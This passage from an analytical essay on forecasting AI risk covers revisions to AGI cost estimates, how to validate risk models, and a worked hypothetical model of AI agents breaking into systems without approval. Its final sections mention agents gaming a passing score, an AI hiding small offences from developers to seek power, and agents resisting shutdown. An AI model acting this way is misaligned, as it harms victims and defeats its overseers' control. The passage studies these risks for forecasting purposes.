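The 16% estimate for cost came from comparing computers with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and would improve by at most 100 times in 15 years. AGI would then be cheap enough only if it needed no more than about a thousandth of the brain's computation. They were 80% sure that AGI would need between one ten-thousandth and 10,000 times the brain's computation. If that uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that AGI needs less than a thousandth is about 17%, close to their 16%. If they had expected hardware to improve 100,000 times, the same curve would have given 50%.

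AI prices have fallen much faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forecast for hardware. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling 13-fold a year, which is 100-fold in less than two years. That figure includes better software, however, while their forecast covers hardware alone. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5 to 10 times a year, and attributes much of the progress at the frontier to models that cost more to run. A task becomes cheap some time after AI first manages it. But for tasks that AI can already do, cost no longer looks like the main barrier. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would do a job for $1 to $10 where a person would cost far more.

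**Chips and power.** Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that anyone would make the necessary investments unless the return was certain. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking rose from 0.7% of US GDP to 1.4% by early 2026. Epoch AI also reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

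**Derailment.** Spending was still growing this fast in November 2026, so nothing had yet derailed progress. If the dangers were spread evenly over the years to 2043, getting through the first three and a half years would raise the chance of avoiding all five from 38% to about 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the danger to grow as AGI came closer, so the true gain is smaller. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, still counted tight regulation and a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

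Setting the cost step to 100% raises the total from 0.4% to 2.5%. Setting all of the first three steps to 100% raises it to 10%, the judges' lowest figure. If the chance of having enough chips and power also rises to 90% and the chance of no derailment to 45%, the total is 24%, about 60 times the original. These replacement values are illustrations, and nobody can score the forecast before 2043. But the steps whose prospects improved most improved together, largely for the same reason. Better algorithms make AI more capable and cheaper to run, and cheaper AI needs fewer chips and attracts more investment. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recognized part of this link when they wrote that production would be easy if AGI needed little computation.

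### When to revise a model

An analyst who had listed the assumptions behind the ten steps in 2023 would have known which to check first. Jackson and colleagues recommend listing each assumption with the evidence for it and the modeller's confidence in it, which they consider easier than validating the whole model. Incident databases, intelligence on attackers and logs of how they use AI systems can then show which assumptions no longer hold. Much of this information is private, so someone needs both access to it and a duty to act on it.

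The workshop's participants considered validation and updating among the least developed parts of the field. Nobody can show that a risk model is valid without outcomes to compare it with, yet the model's purpose is to prevent those outcomes. The participants did not resolve this dilemma, and they had no agreed standard for how much partial evidence is enough. The amount probably depends on the use, since choosing between two safeguards requires less evidence that the model is valid than certifying a system as safe.

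They also did not agree on how often to update. Most thought that new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack or the failure of a core assumption, should prompt a revision. Updating only on a fixed schedule would be too slow in some periods and waste effort in others. Several doubted that the field has enough people to keep up.

Using AI systems as simulated experts, as SaferAI did for most of its cyber models, creates a further problem for testing. The systems supplying the estimates are closely related to those being assessed, and a more capable system may recognise what the estimates are for. Jackson and colleagues want human oversight and checks against outside data, though they do not reject the practice.

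### A small model, built in order

The following hypothetical model shows how a modeller could structure the work so that part of the result can be tested within a year.

1. **Define the event and the period.** During 2027, an AI agent breaks into other organisations' systems without its developer's approval and causes at least $1 billion of damage. A named outside panel decides whether this has happened.
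2. **Take a base rate from precursors.** A register shows four such break-ins in the past year, nearly all harmless, after merging those with a common origin.
3. **Keep few components.** There are two: whether the break-in lasts more than a week, and whether a long break-in causes $1 billion of damage.
4. **Add one shared cause.** There is a 25% chance that developers monitor their agents poorly in 2027, which makes every step more likely.

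| | Good monitoring (75%) | Poor monitoring (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected break-ins | 2 | 10 |
| Share lasting more than a week | 5% | 20% |
| Share of those causing $1 billion of damage | 1% | 5% |
| Expected catastrophes | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one | 0.1% | 9.5% |

The expected number of break-ins is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4, in line with the register. The overall risk is 0.75 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 9.5%, or about 2.5%. Multiplying the row averages would give only 0.7%, because it ignores that the steps depend on the same cause.

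5. **Write down a rival.** The baseline model expects four break-ins again and has no shared cause. Both models use the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of unrelated events, which gives *k* events a probability of e^(−*λ*)*λ*ᵏ/*k*! when the expected number is *λ*.
6. **Publish and freeze.** The modeller posts the definitions, data, code and probabilities before 1 January 2027 and does not touch that version again. Later versions get new names.
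7. **Score both models.** At the end of the year, the better one is the one that gave the higher probability to the actual number of break-ins.

| Break-ins in 2027 | Probability from the model | Probability from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 7% |
| 4 | 7% | 20% |
| 9 | 3.1% | 1.3% |

The baseline will be more accurate if 2027 resembles 2026, and the model will be if the year is much quieter or much worse, as its shared cause implies. One count a year is little evidence, so the modeller should also make a forecast for each developer in each quarter. Five developers would supply 20 observations a year, much as countries do for conflict models, although these observations would not be independent because poor monitoring across the industry would affect several developers at once.

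8. **Set triggers for revision.** The modeller commits in advance to a new version if there are more than eight break-ins, if any lasts more than a week, if a developer stops reporting, or if somebody releases a far more capable agent.

If nine break-ins occur, Bayes' rule raises the probability that monitoring was poor from 25% to more than 99%. If monitoring stays poor, the risk for 2028 is 9.5% instead of 2.5%, and the modeller has learned this without a catastrophe.

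### Can precursors say anything about the catastrophe?

The rise to 9.5% depends on a number that nobody has tested. Suppose a second modeller changes only the last step, making $1 billion of damage ten times as likely in both columns, at 10% and 50%. The overall risk becomes 17%. Both versions give the same forecasts of break-ins and of how long they last, so they will get the same scores every year until a catastrophe happens, and those scores can't show whether the risk is 2.5% or 17%.

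The objection is even stronger for loss of control, because the precursors may work differently from the catastrophe. The agents in the July attack were trying to get a passing score. An AI system seeking lasting power might avoid small offences that would alert its developers, so the number of incidents could fall while the risk rises. Developers also fix weaknesses after each incident, so the next one may not happen the same way. Loss of control would also require much more capable agents. METR judged that those in its catalogue had shown abilities well short of what they would have needed to keep running against a determined effort to shut them down.

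Tests on precursors can still eliminate models. If a model predicts two break-ins and there are ten, it has a mistake in a step that every later step depends on, so its final figure should not be trusted. The tests also limit disagreement to the steps that have no past data. For the last step of the invented model, a researcher could study how often long break-ins by human criminals have caused damage on that scale, or rerun past incidents in a sealed copy of the network and see how far the agents go. Neither source of evidence exists for a permanent loss of human control. In that case, a modeller can only publish the result under several values of the last step (2.5% and 17% in this example) and state that counting incidents will not show which is right.
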